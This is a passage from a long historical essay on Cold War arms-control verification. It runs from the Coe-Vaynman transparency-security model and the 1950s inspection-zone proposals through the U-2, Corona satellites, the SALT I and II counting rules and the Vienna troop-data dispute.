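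The example also treats all secrets as interchangeable. Coe and Vaynman describe a 1951 CIA estimate of what each side would learn from a verified census of armed forces. The agency expected the United States to learn more about subjects such as economic conditions, training and the quality of weapons, because Soviet society was closed. But on atomic research, it expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection, because the Soviets knew little about that work. The American advantage therefore depended on what the inspectors were allowed to see.

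### When a state can accept inspection

A country might accept a treaty with unequal gains if it still ended up safer or richer than it would have been without the agreement. In the *American Political Science Review* in 2020, Coe and Vaynman modeled when this is possible under the transparency-security trade-off.

In the model, country A watches country B, which might secretly build arms, while the two bargain over a dispute. In each round, A either makes B an offer or takes a costly action, such as attacking or starting an arms race. B chooses whether to open itself to inspection and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can still invest in arms, which costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the investment fails, A detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when B is open. Inspection may also improve A's prospects in a war, because inspectors see more than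 the forbidden weapons.

B will keep an agreement only if cheating does not pay:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *δ* discounts the future, *S* is what the two countries together save by having a deal, and *G* is how much better off B would be with the arms than under punishment. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, since A will find out if the investment succeeds and may find out if it fails, and the right side is what B can expect to gain. Coe and Vaynman call the need for a high enough *τ* the transparency requirement. If A can meet it with spies or other outside sources, the two countries can make a deal without inspection.

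Otherwise B has to open up, and the deal must satisfy a second condition, the security requirement:

1 + *δW* − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*W* is what A would get from a conflict with an open B, *N* is what B would have once armed, and *V* is what B would have without a deal. The right side is the total value available over all future rounds. A deal has to give A at least as much as A could get by exploiting what the inspectors had learned, and B at least as much as B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming. If inspection raises *W* too far, the total value is too small to satisfy both.

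Suppose *δ* is 0.9, so that the total is 10, and *k* and *λ* are both 0.1. B expects 3 without a deal and 7 once armed. If A would otherwise put up with B's arming, a deal saves only the expected cost of that arming, about 0.53. A then needs roughly a 50 percent chance of catching each failed attempt. The security requirement holds as long as *W* is below about 6.7. The deal works if inspection that provides this 50 percent chance gives A a *W* of 6. But if the same inspection also shows A where B keeps its bombers, raising *W* to 7, A would do better to use the information than to keep the agreement. B can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out.

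This model bears directly on the Soviet refusal because in it a state may reject inspection even if it has nothing forbidden to hide, for fear of what else the inspectors will learn. Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use visits to his palaces and security offices to help overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

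In the basic model, only one country is under inspection. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend it to two countries that can each arm and inspect the other, and find that no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either of them. The trade-off tends to be worse for a closed state, where the government controls the press and the army runs the relevant factories, so inspectors are more likely to come across other secrets. An open country cannot solve this by offering to open itself further. But neither condition requires equal gains. In the example of the 100 sites, the 80 discoveries would prevent a treaty if they helped the United States win a war. Otherwise, the Soviet Union could accept them.

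The model reduces arming to a yes-or-no choice and assumes that both countries know all the values in the formulas. In 1955 the United States wanted the photographs in large part because it did not know how strong the Soviet Union was. The model also assumes that inspection cannot reveal anything to the inspected country's advantage, because the country would already have published it. But other countries may not believe a closed state when it publishes reassuring facts about itself, and the assumption excludes Eisenhower's hope that photographs would calm both sides.

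Later work has addressed some of the earlier model's omissions. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied technologies with both civilian and military uses, which the earlier model treats mainly as harder to monitor. Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to the New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

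### Equal areas, 1956–1957

While the two governments argued over Open Skies, their negotiators began looking for smaller areas to inspect. In early 1956 the United States suggested a trial zone of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles. It would have no sensitive military installations, but would contain a permanent naval installation, an air force unit and an army combat unit for the inspectors to practice on. Such a zone would equalize what each side saw by excluding most of what either side wanted to know. Gromyko objected that the Americans were again separating control from disarmament.

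The Soviet Union first offered aerial inspection of a specific area on 17 November 1956, while Soviet troops were in Hungary and British and French forces were in Egypt. As late as October, Eisenhower had complained to Bulganin that the Soviet Union had rejected Open Skies. Bulganin made the offer in a declaration on disarmament, which he enclosed with a letter to Eisenhower about the fighting in Egypt. The declaration said the Soviet Union was prepared to consider aerial photography in Europe up to 800 kilometers east and west of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces.

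The zone's eastern edge, 800 kilometers from the border between the two German states, lay near the Soviet frontier, so the Soviet Union would have exposed its forces in East Germany and Poland but little of its own territory. The zone did not include the United States either. The offer was therefore fairly even between the two powers, but their allies would have undergone most of the inspection. The zone also left out most of the bomber bases that had led Eisenhower to propose Open Skies.

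The American counterproposal of 9 April 1957 moved the European zone east. The new zone ran from 5 to 30 degrees east longitude and from 45 degrees north to the Pole. Its middle was in Poland, and its eastern edge was just short of Leningrad and Kiev. A second zone covered Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union complained that the European zone covered much more of the Warsaw Pact than of NATO. On 30 April it proposed moving the zone's center closer to the line dividing Germany and ending the zone at 54 degrees north. Washington disliked this version because it might perpetuate the division of Germany.

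For the Far Eastern zone, the Soviet Union proposed larger areas on both sides. According to Boulden, it offered to open 7,129,000 square kilometers of its own territory in exchange for 7,063,000 in the United States. The two areas differ by less than 1 percent, but the American area is about three quarters of the whole country, including Alaska, while the Soviet area is a little under a third of the Soviet Union.

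Equal areas also did not contain equal numbers of military and industrial sites. Much of the Soviet zone would have been thinly settled Siberia, and the Americans did not regard a stretch of Soviet territory with few installations as a fair exchange for the same area of the United States. This objection was reasonable, but it left out what each side already knew. Suppose the American zone had 60 military sites and the Soviet zone 10, with the same rates of prior knowledge as in the earlier example:

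| Invented example | American zone | Soviet zone |
|---|---|---|
| Area in square kilometers | about 7 million | about 7 million |
| Military sites | 60 | 10 |
| Sites the other side already knows | 54 | 2 |
| New sites after inspection | 6 | 8 |

The United States would open six times as many sites as the Soviet Union but still learn slightly more. Each government could honestly call the exchange unfair by citing a different row of the table. Area was the only row that both could check before signing, which may explain why they stated it to the nearest thousand square kilometers.

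### The Arctic plan and the veto of 1958

In May 1957 Dulles suggested starting in an area with less to inspect. He wanted a substantial zone wherever the two sides could quickly agree on one, so that they could test the inspection methods and each other's good faith. The Arctic had few installations and none of Europe's political problems, and Canada was sympathetic.

By August the idea had become part of a much larger package. On behalf of the United States, Britain, France and Canada, Dulles offered to open all of the continental United States, Alaska and Canada to inspection in exchange for the whole Soviet Union. If Moscow refused, the zone could shrink to American, Soviet, Canadian, Danish and Norwegian territory north of the Arctic Circle, but only if the Soviet Union also accepted a zone in Europe. The larger European version stretched from the Atlantic to the Urals, and even the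 smaller one had to include some Soviet territory. A Western working paper then made all of its provisions inseparable. Dulles had begun with a modest trial that the two countries could agree on quickly, but the Western powers had now tied it to the hardest question in the negotiations.

The Soviet Union rejected the package on 27 August and called it a trick. It said flights over barren, thinly inhabited stretches of the Arctic would produce nothing useful for disarmament or for preventing a surprise attack. The UN's disarmament subcommittee broke up soon afterward without setting a date to meet again.

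In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council that the United States had often sent bombers with nuclear weapons over the Arctic toward Soviet territory, in response to signals from its radar line in the far north. The American delegate replied that Moscow had turned down inspection of that region. The complaint led the United States to revive the idea, and on 28 April it asked the Council to discuss an Arctic inspection zone. The zone would cover all territory north of the Arctic Circle belonging to the five Arctic countries, along with Alaska, the eastern end of Siberia and nearby areas as far south as 50 degrees north.

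Ten of the Council's eleven members voted for the plan on 2 May, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, had, unusually, spoken in its favor, saying it might provide a "first frail basis" for some trust. The Soviet delegate called it an attempt at espionage. That charge was hard to reconcile with the claim of the previous August that there was nothing useful to see.

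Moscow had a better argument available. The zone covered the bombers' route over the Pole, but none of the 48 states extends as far north as 50 degrees, so Soviet inspectors could not have watched any air base in those states. They might have seen American bombers on their way but not the crews preparing them for takeoff. Both sides had fewer secrets in the Arctic, which made inspection there easier to agree on but less useful as a warning.

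The Soviet Union did accept on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty the following year. Coe and Vaynman take this as a sign that it did not object to inspection in principle but refused it when its own military secrets were at risk. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, was willing to go further than the Arctic and offered Khrushchev inspection of all or part of Canada in return for similar access to Soviet territory. Khrushchev answered by reminding him of the Soviet proposal for Europe.

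### The Surprise Attack Conference

Eisenhower then suggested that experts study the technical side of preventing surprise attack, and Khrushchev agreed. Ten countries met from 10 November to 18 December 1958. The Soviet Union insisted beforehand that any methods the conference recommended be combined with definite steps toward disarmament, so the talks began with the same disagreement as in 1955.

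The American papers concentrated on weapons. One described how to monitor long-range bombers through a complete aerial survey of a country and ground inspections of its military airfields. The Soviet delegation, which again concentrated on zones, proposed aerial and ground inspection in central Europe and aerial inspection of eastern Siberia and the western half of the United States, as well as Iran, Japan and Okinawa. Moscow had objected when the West tied its Arctic zone to Europe, but it now made the Siberian-American zone conditional on a European one.

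The Soviet delegation also proposed that each country photograph itself. Representatives of the other side could ride along, and a center with staff from both sides would process and interpret the film. Boulden calls this a narrow approach to inspection. Still, it seems to have been a serious attempt to prevent unwanted discoveries, because a country that operates the aircraft and cameras can keep them away from secrets unrelated to the agreement. It can also keep them away from a hidden bomber base. A lot would have depended on who chose the route and how much notice the crew had. If the Americans could name any place in the zone and fly there the same day, using Soviet pilots would have made little difference, and the photographs would still have served as target maps. If Soviet officials chose the route, they could have avoided anything they wanted to hide.

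The conference adjourned in December and never met again. In 1959 the Soviet Union presented the UN with a plan for general disarmament that acknowledged the underlying problem more openly. According to Coe and Vaynman, the plan described a contradiction between giving foreign inspectors access to military sites and the fear that, until disarmament was complete, the information could be used against the inspected country. The Soviets wanted to expand inspection in step with disarmament. This would have protected them, since American inspectors would not have seen much until there were fewer weapons to aim at what they found. It would also have made the first cuts the hardest to verify, a weakness it shared with the Soviet proposal of 1948.

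Talks resumed in 1960 with inspection zones as a minor part of larger disarmament proposals. By then a ban on nuclear tests was getting most of the attention, and the four powers had planned another summit for May. The summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 that had been photographing Soviet territory without permission. Diefenbaker announced that the Canadian offer still stood, but he received no reply.

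## Satellites and observation without consent, 1956–1972

### Balloons and the U-2

American military aircraft often entered Soviet airspace without permission in the decade after the Second World War, mostly on shallow flights near the border, according to an official history of American spy planes by the CIA (1992). In January 1956 the Air Force began a more ambitious project, which became known as Genetrix. It released camera balloons in Europe for the wind to carry east across the Soviet Union. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had designed the project. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the State Department's published records, the Air Force assigned it to the Strategic Air Command in March 1955. On 28 June, about three weeks before Eisenhower made his offer in Geneva, the State Department received a request to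 cooperate.

Nobody could steer the balloons. According to the CIA history, many drifted south toward the Black Sea and the deserts of China, missing the northern regions that the Air Force most wanted to see, and only 34 of the 516 launches produced useful photographs. The balloons still covered 1.12 million square miles, or almost 10 percent of the Soviet Union and China combined, according to SPYSCAPE's *Project Genetrix*, which cites a book from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that runs American spy satellites.

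Each balloon carried a steel bar 91 centimeters long, which happened to match the wavelength of a Soviet radar. The bar resonated when the radar's pulses struck it, and American and NATO stations used the resonance to locate several radars they had not known about.

The Soviets shot down some of the balloons and displayed captured cameras and gasbags in Moscow. On 5 February 1956 Gromyko complained to Bohlen of "a gross violation of Soviet airspace," as CAFE's *The Ownership of the Upper Air* recounts. Eisenhower stopped the launches within days. He thought the photographs were not worth giving the Soviets a legitimate cause for irritation.

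A pilot could steer the U-2, which the CIA had almost ready by then. It was an unarmed jet with long glider wings that flew at about 72,000 feet, higher than any Soviet fighter or antiaircraft weapon the CIA knew of. Eisenhower had followed its development while preparing for Geneva. He said during that period that he would try Open Skies once and send the U-2 if the Soviets refused, a remark the CIA history takes from a book by Michael Beschloss. So he expected to get photographs whatever Khrushchev answered, but he probably still preferred permission because he worried that secret flights might start a war.

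The CIA told Eisenhower that Soviet radar would probably not detect the U-2. It based this on a 1952 study of Soviet radars from the Second World War and on tests with American radars, which turned out to be worse than Soviet ones at tracking high-altitude targets. In May 1956 the agency's own scientists concluded that detection "can therefore be assumed," but the project's leaders took little notice. The Soviet Union protested the first flights that summer and tried to intercept them. Eisenhower then insisted on approving each flight himself, and months often passed without one. By 1 May 1960 U-2s had made 24 deep flights over the Soviet Union, including the one that failed, and had photographed about 1.3 million square miles, or 15 percent of the country.

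Even this limited coverage ended the "bomber gap." The 30 or more Bison bombers that observers reported in 1955 were the same ten aircraft, which had circled out of sight and returned. U-2 photographs showed that the Soviet Union was not building a large force of long-range bombers, and Eisenhower used this to resist demands for a bigger American bomber force.

The photographs also helped American officers plan an attack. Most of their earlier information on Soviet targets dated from the Second World War or shortly afterward. The U-2 found many new targets and fixed the exact positions of others. It also recorded signals from Soviet air defenses, which helped planners choose routes for American bombers. The CIA history describes this help with war planning as one of the program's greatest contributions. Soviet officials had predicted that photography under Open Skies would help the United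 States plan an attack. Their objection was well founded, even though Eisenhower also used the pictures to hold down American military spending.

### The search for Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December 1958 a Soviet delegate told the Surprise Attack Conference that ICBMs were already in mass production. In fact, the Soviets were having trouble with their first ICBM, the SS-6, and launched none from their test range at Tyuratam from the end of May 1958 to mid-February 1959.

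American agencies knew the Soviets had paused testing but disagreed on why. The CIA thought the missile had problems, while the Air Force thought it was ready to deploy. In February 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told the Senate that the Soviet Union might have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s. This supposed Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap."

McElroy told Eisenhower that critics in Congress would not believe reassurances from Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, without photographs. The SS-6 was so large that it probably had to travel by rail, and earlier photographs showed tracks running up to the launch pad at Tyuratam, so the U-2s could look for missile sites along the railways instead of searching the whole country. A flight in February 1960 took excellent photographs, but they showed no missile sites. Afterward the Air Force still believed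 the Soviets had deployed as many as 100 missiles, while the Army, Navy and CIA doubted that they had deployed any.

The Air Force's position was hard to refute with so little coverage. Suppose the Soviets had ten missile sites and the U-2s had photographed a random 15 percent of the country. The chance of missing all ten would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent. Searching along railways reduced that chance, but only if the analysts were right that the missiles moved by rail.

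The flights were also becoming more dangerous. In March 1960 Air Force experts warned the CIA that a new Soviet antiaircraft missile could probably hit a plane at 70,000 feet if its operators had enough warning. On 1 May one of these missiles disabled Francis Gary Powers's U-2 at 70,500 feet near Sverdlovsk. He had been heading for Yur'ya and Plesetsk, in the north. Both were on the following year's list of probable ICBM sites, so he might have settled the argument if he had reached them. Eisenhower ended flights over the Soviet Union after the shootdown.

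### Corona

The replacement arrived three and a half months later. Corona was a series of satellites that photographed the ground on film and dropped it back to earth in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in the air. The program had been failing since January 1959. The first fully successful mission left on 18 August 1960 and returned 3,000 feet of film, which covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, according to NRO's *CORONA*. In a day, one satellite had photographed more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had in four years. (The NRO also claims it returned more film than the whole U-2 program, but this cannot be right, since the CIA history counts about 1.3 million feet from the U-2.)

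The early photographs could show objects about 40 feet across, which was enough to find an airfield or a missile site but not to examine a missile. By 1972 they could show objects six to ten feet across, and a single mission could last 19 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*. The last of 145 launches was on 25 May 1972. CIA's *About CORONA* puts the total coverage at about 750 million square miles, roughly 13 times the land area of the earth. The satellites therefore photographed many places repeatedly, so analysts could compare pictures of a site from different months and see what had changed.

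### How the missile estimate fell

American estimates of Soviet ICBMs fell sharply in 1961. A CIA document, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives the forecasts that the agencies had made the year before. The agencies' joint estimate of September 1961 appears in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, along with the Air Force's dissent:

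| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The CIA's forecast for 1961 had been 6 to 15 times too high, if the September estimate was right. Even the Army and Navy, whose forecast was the lowest, had expected at least twice as many missiles as in the new estimate.

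Analysts learned what a Soviet missile site looked like from photographs of the test ranges, then searched for the same layout elsewhere. They found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places they had not suspected. Many of the places they had suspected were empty. The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where they thought ICBMs were most likely. In the example of the ten sites, covering half of the right areas would reduce the chance of missing every site to about one in a thousand. The two unexpected complexes suggested that the agencies might not be looking in all the right areas, and the upper figure of 25 allowed for a few sites they had not found.

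The agencies did not lower their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, and now had more confidence in it. They had identified about 50 sites with some 200 launch pads between the Baltic and southern Ukraine. They had thought that mobile units carried these missiles, but learned that the missiles used fixed sites. The Soviet Union was therefore strong against Europe but weak against the United States, which Khrushchev's boasts had obscured.

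Satellites were probably the main reason for the correction, but the evidence is less direct than many accounts suggest. Censors removed the passages on sources before the Office of the Historian published the estimate, and the remaining text does not mention satellites. It does say that coverage of suspected sites had improved greatly since mid-1960, which is consistent with the use of Corona photographs. But the CIA was already reconsidering its forecast in May 1961, and a joint estimate in June reduced the number of launchers to between 50 and 100. A later State Department record described even that range as probably too high. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, says the September estimate also used reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West.

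The Air Force disagreed with the new estimate. The SS-6 had performed well in tests, so the Air Force assumed that the Soviets would have deployed it in substantial numbers. The other agencies thought the missile was too cumbersome and that Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a smaller one. Photographs could show that most suspected sites were empty, but not why.

Satellite photographs were a poor guide to the more distant future because they could show silos under construction but not decisions to build more. Analysts counted too many Soviet missiles in 1960 but were soon predicting too few. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasts in the 1960s generally underestimated the Soviet buildup, although they were more accurate for the near term. By 1 October 1972, the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to an American report on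 The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

The lower count did not stop the American buildup either, though it did restrain it somewhat. Gresham says the head of the Strategic Air Command was pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The corrected estimate made such numbers harder to justify, but the United States still built about 1,000 after learning that the Soviet Union had perhaps 25 ICBMs.

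### Why the Soviet Union came to tolerate satellites

In June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a UN declaration of principles for outer space. One clause repeated the old complaint about espionage, describing the use of satellites to collect intelligence on foreign territory as incompatible with mankind's aims in space. The Soviets dropped this demand in the autumn of 1963, and the General Assembly's declaration on outer space that December contained no such ban. Astronautics Now says a tacit agreement to tolerate satellite photography existed within five years of Open Skies. That date seems too early, given the 1962 proposal, though the Soviets had by then lived with American satellites for almost two years.

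One reason for the change was that the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites. The first successful one flew in April 1962, two months before the proposal, so having the technology did not by itself end the opposition. But by the autumn of 1963, Soviet satellites were returning film regularly, and a ban would have taken away something Moscow was using.

Soviet satellites probably provided less new information than Corona did, because so much about the United States was already public. But they could help missile planners find the exact positions of silos, which a newspaper report that the Air Force was building them in Montana did not give. The Soviet Union could also use the satellites to watch China, with which it was by then quarreling openly. Moscow therefore had reason to keep its satellites even if it gained less from them than Washington did from its own.

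The law also favored the Soviets less in space than in the air. A balloon or a U-2 enters a country's airspace, which the country has a recognized right to control. No treaty defined where that airspace ended, and a satellite cannot orbit the earth without crossing other countries. The Soviet Union had itself set the precedent in 1957, when it flew Sputnik over the United States without asking permission, so it could not easily object to American satellites passing overhead. In its 1962 proposal, it objected to their purpose instead, but an observer on the ground would have had trouble telling a camera satellite from a scientific one.

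Satellites were also very hard to stop. The Soviets had needed almost four years to shoot down an airplane at 70,500 feet, and Corona flew roughly 100 miles up at several miles a second. A Soviet antisatellite weapon was not ready for testing until later in the 1960s. This probably explains why the Soviets did not attack the first American satellites, but not why they withdrew their diplomatic objection, which they could easily have maintained. A better explanation for the withdrawal is that the Soviets had satellites of their own. This also gave them a reason not to attack American satellites once they could, because the United States might have responded in kind.

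American secrecy may have made it easier for Soviet leaders to allow the satellite flights. Ruffner (1995), in *CORONA*, a CIA collection of documents, notes that the program remained among the government's most closely guarded secrets until President Clinton ordered its declassification. The United States did not publish Corona's photographs or boast about them, so Soviet leaders did not have to explain to their own public why they allowed the flights. Unlike the U-2, a satellite also gave them no pilot or wreckage to display.

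### The rules of 1972

On 26 May 1972, the day after the last Corona launch, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that turned this tolerance into a legal obligation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defenses, and the Interim Agreement limited launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years. Together they completed the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, much research had gone into finding ways to verify such agreements without access to the other country's territory.

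Both agreements rely on "national technical means of verification." These are a state's own instruments for observing another state from outside its territory, above all satellites. The text of the ABM Treaty in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) does not define the term or mention satellites, so neither government had to acknowledge what it was flying. Article XII sets three rules, which the Interim Agreement repeats:

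1. Each country uses its own technical means to check compliance, in a manner consistent with international law.
2. Neither country interferes with the other's technical means when they operate in this way.
3. Neither country uses deliberate concealment that impedes verification by those means.

The reference to international law presumably meant that the rules protected satellites in orbit but not flights like the U-2's.

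The third rule, which banned deliberate concealment, was the largest concession. The Soviet Union gave up little by promising not to interfere with American satellites, because by 1972 it could not easily have kept their cameras away and it wanted to protect its own satellites. But it could have covered new missile silos or moved equipment when no satellite was overhead, and the ban made this a breach.

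The rule exempted each country's existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. A shipyard that had always fitted out submarines under a roof could keep doing so, but a new roof built to block satellites would have been a violation. A roof's purpose was hard to determine from satellite images. Six days before the signing, the American delegation said it attached particular importance to applying the rule to places where submarines were fitting out or berthing, according to *Interim Agreement* (1972), the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the agreement and the negotiators' statements.

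The new Standing Consultative Commission gave the two governments a place to discuss suspicious activity. If American analysts saw a new cover over a shipyard, the United States could ask about it there. The Soviets could explain it, but Article XIII made providing information voluntary, and the commission could not send inspectors.

The arrangement avoided much of the dispute over Open Skies because it gave American officials no new access to Soviet territory. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the United States could now detect enough cheating from outside to make a deal without inspection. Satellites also revealed Soviet targets, but the United States already had those pictures and would have kept taking them without a treaty, so the Soviets could not have regained their secrecy by refusing to sign.

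### What the limits counted

The negotiators limited things that satellites could see. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, such as ICBM silos and submarine missile tubes, but not the missiles themselves. A silo takes months to build and cannot move. Missile submarines move at sea, but they are built and docked in known places, and each type has a fixed number of tubes. A satellite that passes over regularly therefore has many chances to count the silos and submarines.

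The agreement stopped both countries from starting new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It did not say how many launchers either side had. The United States relied on its own count of Soviet launchers, and the Soviet Union did not have to provide a list. For submarines, a protocol did set numbers:

| Limit in 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
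| Missile launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 |

The Soviet Union said its higher limits partly compensated for British and French submarines and for American submarine bases abroad. The United States rejected this reasoning but accepted the numbers. Once each side could count the other's launchers itself, they could agree on unequal limits without agreeing on the reason for them.

The ABM Treaty worked in a similar way. Each country could have two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with up to 100 launchers in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The treaty also limited the large radars that guided the defense. These radars were useful to count because they were big and slow to build. The treaty banned mobile defensive systems.

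The negotiators failed to agree on a similar ban for mobile ICBMs, which a truck or train could have moved between satellite passes. To conclude the agreement, the American delegation dropped its demand for this ban on 20 May. It said instead that it would consider any deployment of mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but the Soviets did not sign this statement.

Even for silos, a satellite might show that the dimensions were within the agreed limit without settling whether the missile inside was too big. The two sides agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. If both the width and the depth grew by 15 percent, the silo's volume would grow by about 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52), and it could hold a much larger missile. The agreement also prohibited converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviets would not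 accept a common definition of a heavy missile. The United States announced its own definition, based on volume, on the day of the signing.

Weapons that were easy to see were also not always limited. The Interim Agreement left out bombers, even though heavy bombers are easy to see on an airfield. The Soviet Union had an estimated 195 heavy bombers and tankers in October 1972, according to the report on The Black Vault.

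Warheads were much harder to count. A silo looks the same from above whether its missile has one warhead or three. By 1972 the United States was putting several warheads on each of some of its missiles, and the agreement did not restrict this. Because the United States was still the more open country, Soviet officials could follow its program through congressional debates and the press. The Americans had no equivalent Soviet sources and would have to look for signs of multiple warheads in Soviet missile tests.

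The count also left out stored missiles. In 1961 American analysts thought the Soviets probably had two spare missiles for each medium-range launcher. They estimated 250 to 300 launchers, which would mean another 500 to 600 missiles that a launcher count missed. Spare ICBMs were less useful if a war destroyed the silos before crews could reload them, so counting launchers was a reasonable way to measure what each side could fire at first, but not how many missiles it owned.

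Factory output was also hidden from satellites. A satellite could photograph a missile plant's roof, railway sidings and perhaps a few large crates, but it could not count what workers were assembling inside. Satellites today can photograph the outside of a data center in much the same way. The 1972 agreements did not require either government to tell the other how many missiles its factories had made or where it kept the spares.

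## Declared numbers and on-site inspectors, 1973–1991

### American figures for both sides

In the arms talks of the 1970s, the American delegation usually supplied the figures for Soviet weapons as well as its own. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, said at a 1994 conference that the Soviets waited for an American number and then said yes or no, or sometimes added or subtracted a little (Savranskaya and Welch 1994, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*). The Soviets disclosed almost nothing this way, and their General Staff learned from the American figures for Soviet silos how well the United States could count them.

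Soviet diplomats also knew little about their own country's weapons. In another session, a record of which the National Security Archive holds, Dobrynin said he used the Western name Backfire for a Soviet bomber even in his telegrams to Moscow, because he did not know the Russian one. He once asked Gromyko, by then foreign minister, why the negotiators could not visit a factory or an airfield to see what bombers existed. Such visits were impossible because the bombers were top secret.

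Toward the end of the SALT II talks, the Soviet Union handed over its own figures for launchers and heavy bombers. Vladimir Semyonov, who led its delegation, told his American counterpart that he had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history" and that this might not be a bad thing, according to *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Dobrynin therefore exaggerated when he claimed in 1994 that the Soviets had never given a figure for their nuclear arms.

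The two governments signed the agreed figures along with the treaty on 18 June 1979. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1979) reproduces them:

| Weapons on 1 November 1978 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – for missiles with multiple warheads | 550 | 576 |
| Missile launchers on submarines | 656 | 950 |
| – for missiles with multiple warheads | 496 | 128 |
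| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |

This was a baseline declaration, a state's initial statement of what it holds, which others can use to check later counts. The Soviets declared 2,504 launchers and bombers, and the Americans 2,284. SALT II set an equal limit of 2,400, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981, so the Soviets would have had to scrap 254 and the Americans 34.

According to FAS, the United States did not rely on the Soviet figures to verify the treaty, since it had its own count from satellites and other national technical means. The figures were still useful because, if American analysts later found an extra silo, Moscow could not easily say that they had started from the wrong number. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* gives two reasons for a state not to lie in such a declaration. It would have to keep a second set of books, which many officials would know about, and the other side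 would compare the figures with its own intelligence. That comparison is a strong deterrent to lying about silos but a much weaker one for anything under a roof.

A declaration of silos could not show how many warheads were inside, so the negotiators agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them.

While the Soviet Union was releasing these totals, it was also encrypting telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. American stations intercepted these signals, which helped them work out how much weight the missile could carry, which SALT II limited, and how accurate it was, which the treaty did not limit. According to SIPRI, the Soviets began encrypting telemetry in the mid-1970s, after learning from spies how good American monitoring was. SALT II allowed encryption unless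 it impeded verification, and the two governments then quarreled over when it did.

In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty. The Senate never approved it.

### The troop-data dispute in Vienna

Soldiers are harder to count than missile silos because a satellite photograph of a barracks does not show how many men sleep there or whether they should be counted under the treaty.

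In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in Central Europe. The talks covered forces in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on the NATO side and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the Pact side. NATO thought the Pact had many more ground troops there and wanted both alliances to reduce to a common ceiling of about 700,000. The Soviet Union denied the imbalance and insisted on "equal security." It also objected to the word "balanced" in the name of the talks, according to the conservative Heritage Foundation's paper *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*.

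The Pact gave no total of its own for more than two years. In the summer of 1976 it declared 805,000 ground troops. NATO had estimated 925,000 in 1973, according to the news agency NZPA-Reuter, and by August 1976 the CIA (1976) estimated 950,000. The declared total was 120,000 below the older Western estimate and 145,000 below the newer one.

The talks could not get around this gap, because the size of each side's cut depended on where it started:

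| | NATO | Pact, by the CIA's count | Pact, by its own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops in 1976 | 790,000 | 950,000 | 805,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | 90,000 | 250,000 | 105,000 |

By its own count, the Pact was about level with NATO and would make a similar cut, but by the CIA's count it would have to withdraw or disband almost three times as many men as NATO. If the CIA was right but NATO accepted the Pact's figure to get an agreement, the Pact could have sent 105,000 men home in front of witnesses and still had 845,000, far above the ceiling. If the Pact was right but accepted the CIA's figure, it would have ended up with only 555,000.

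Border guards and internal security troops could explain the gap only if Western analysts had misclassified some of them. The CIA (1973) estimated that the three Eastern European countries had 120,000 to 175,000 of these troops, about the size of the gap, some with tanks and nearly as capable as regular soldiers. But the CIA had already left them out of its estimates for the talks, and NATO (1977) also left paramilitary forces out of the data it collected from its members.

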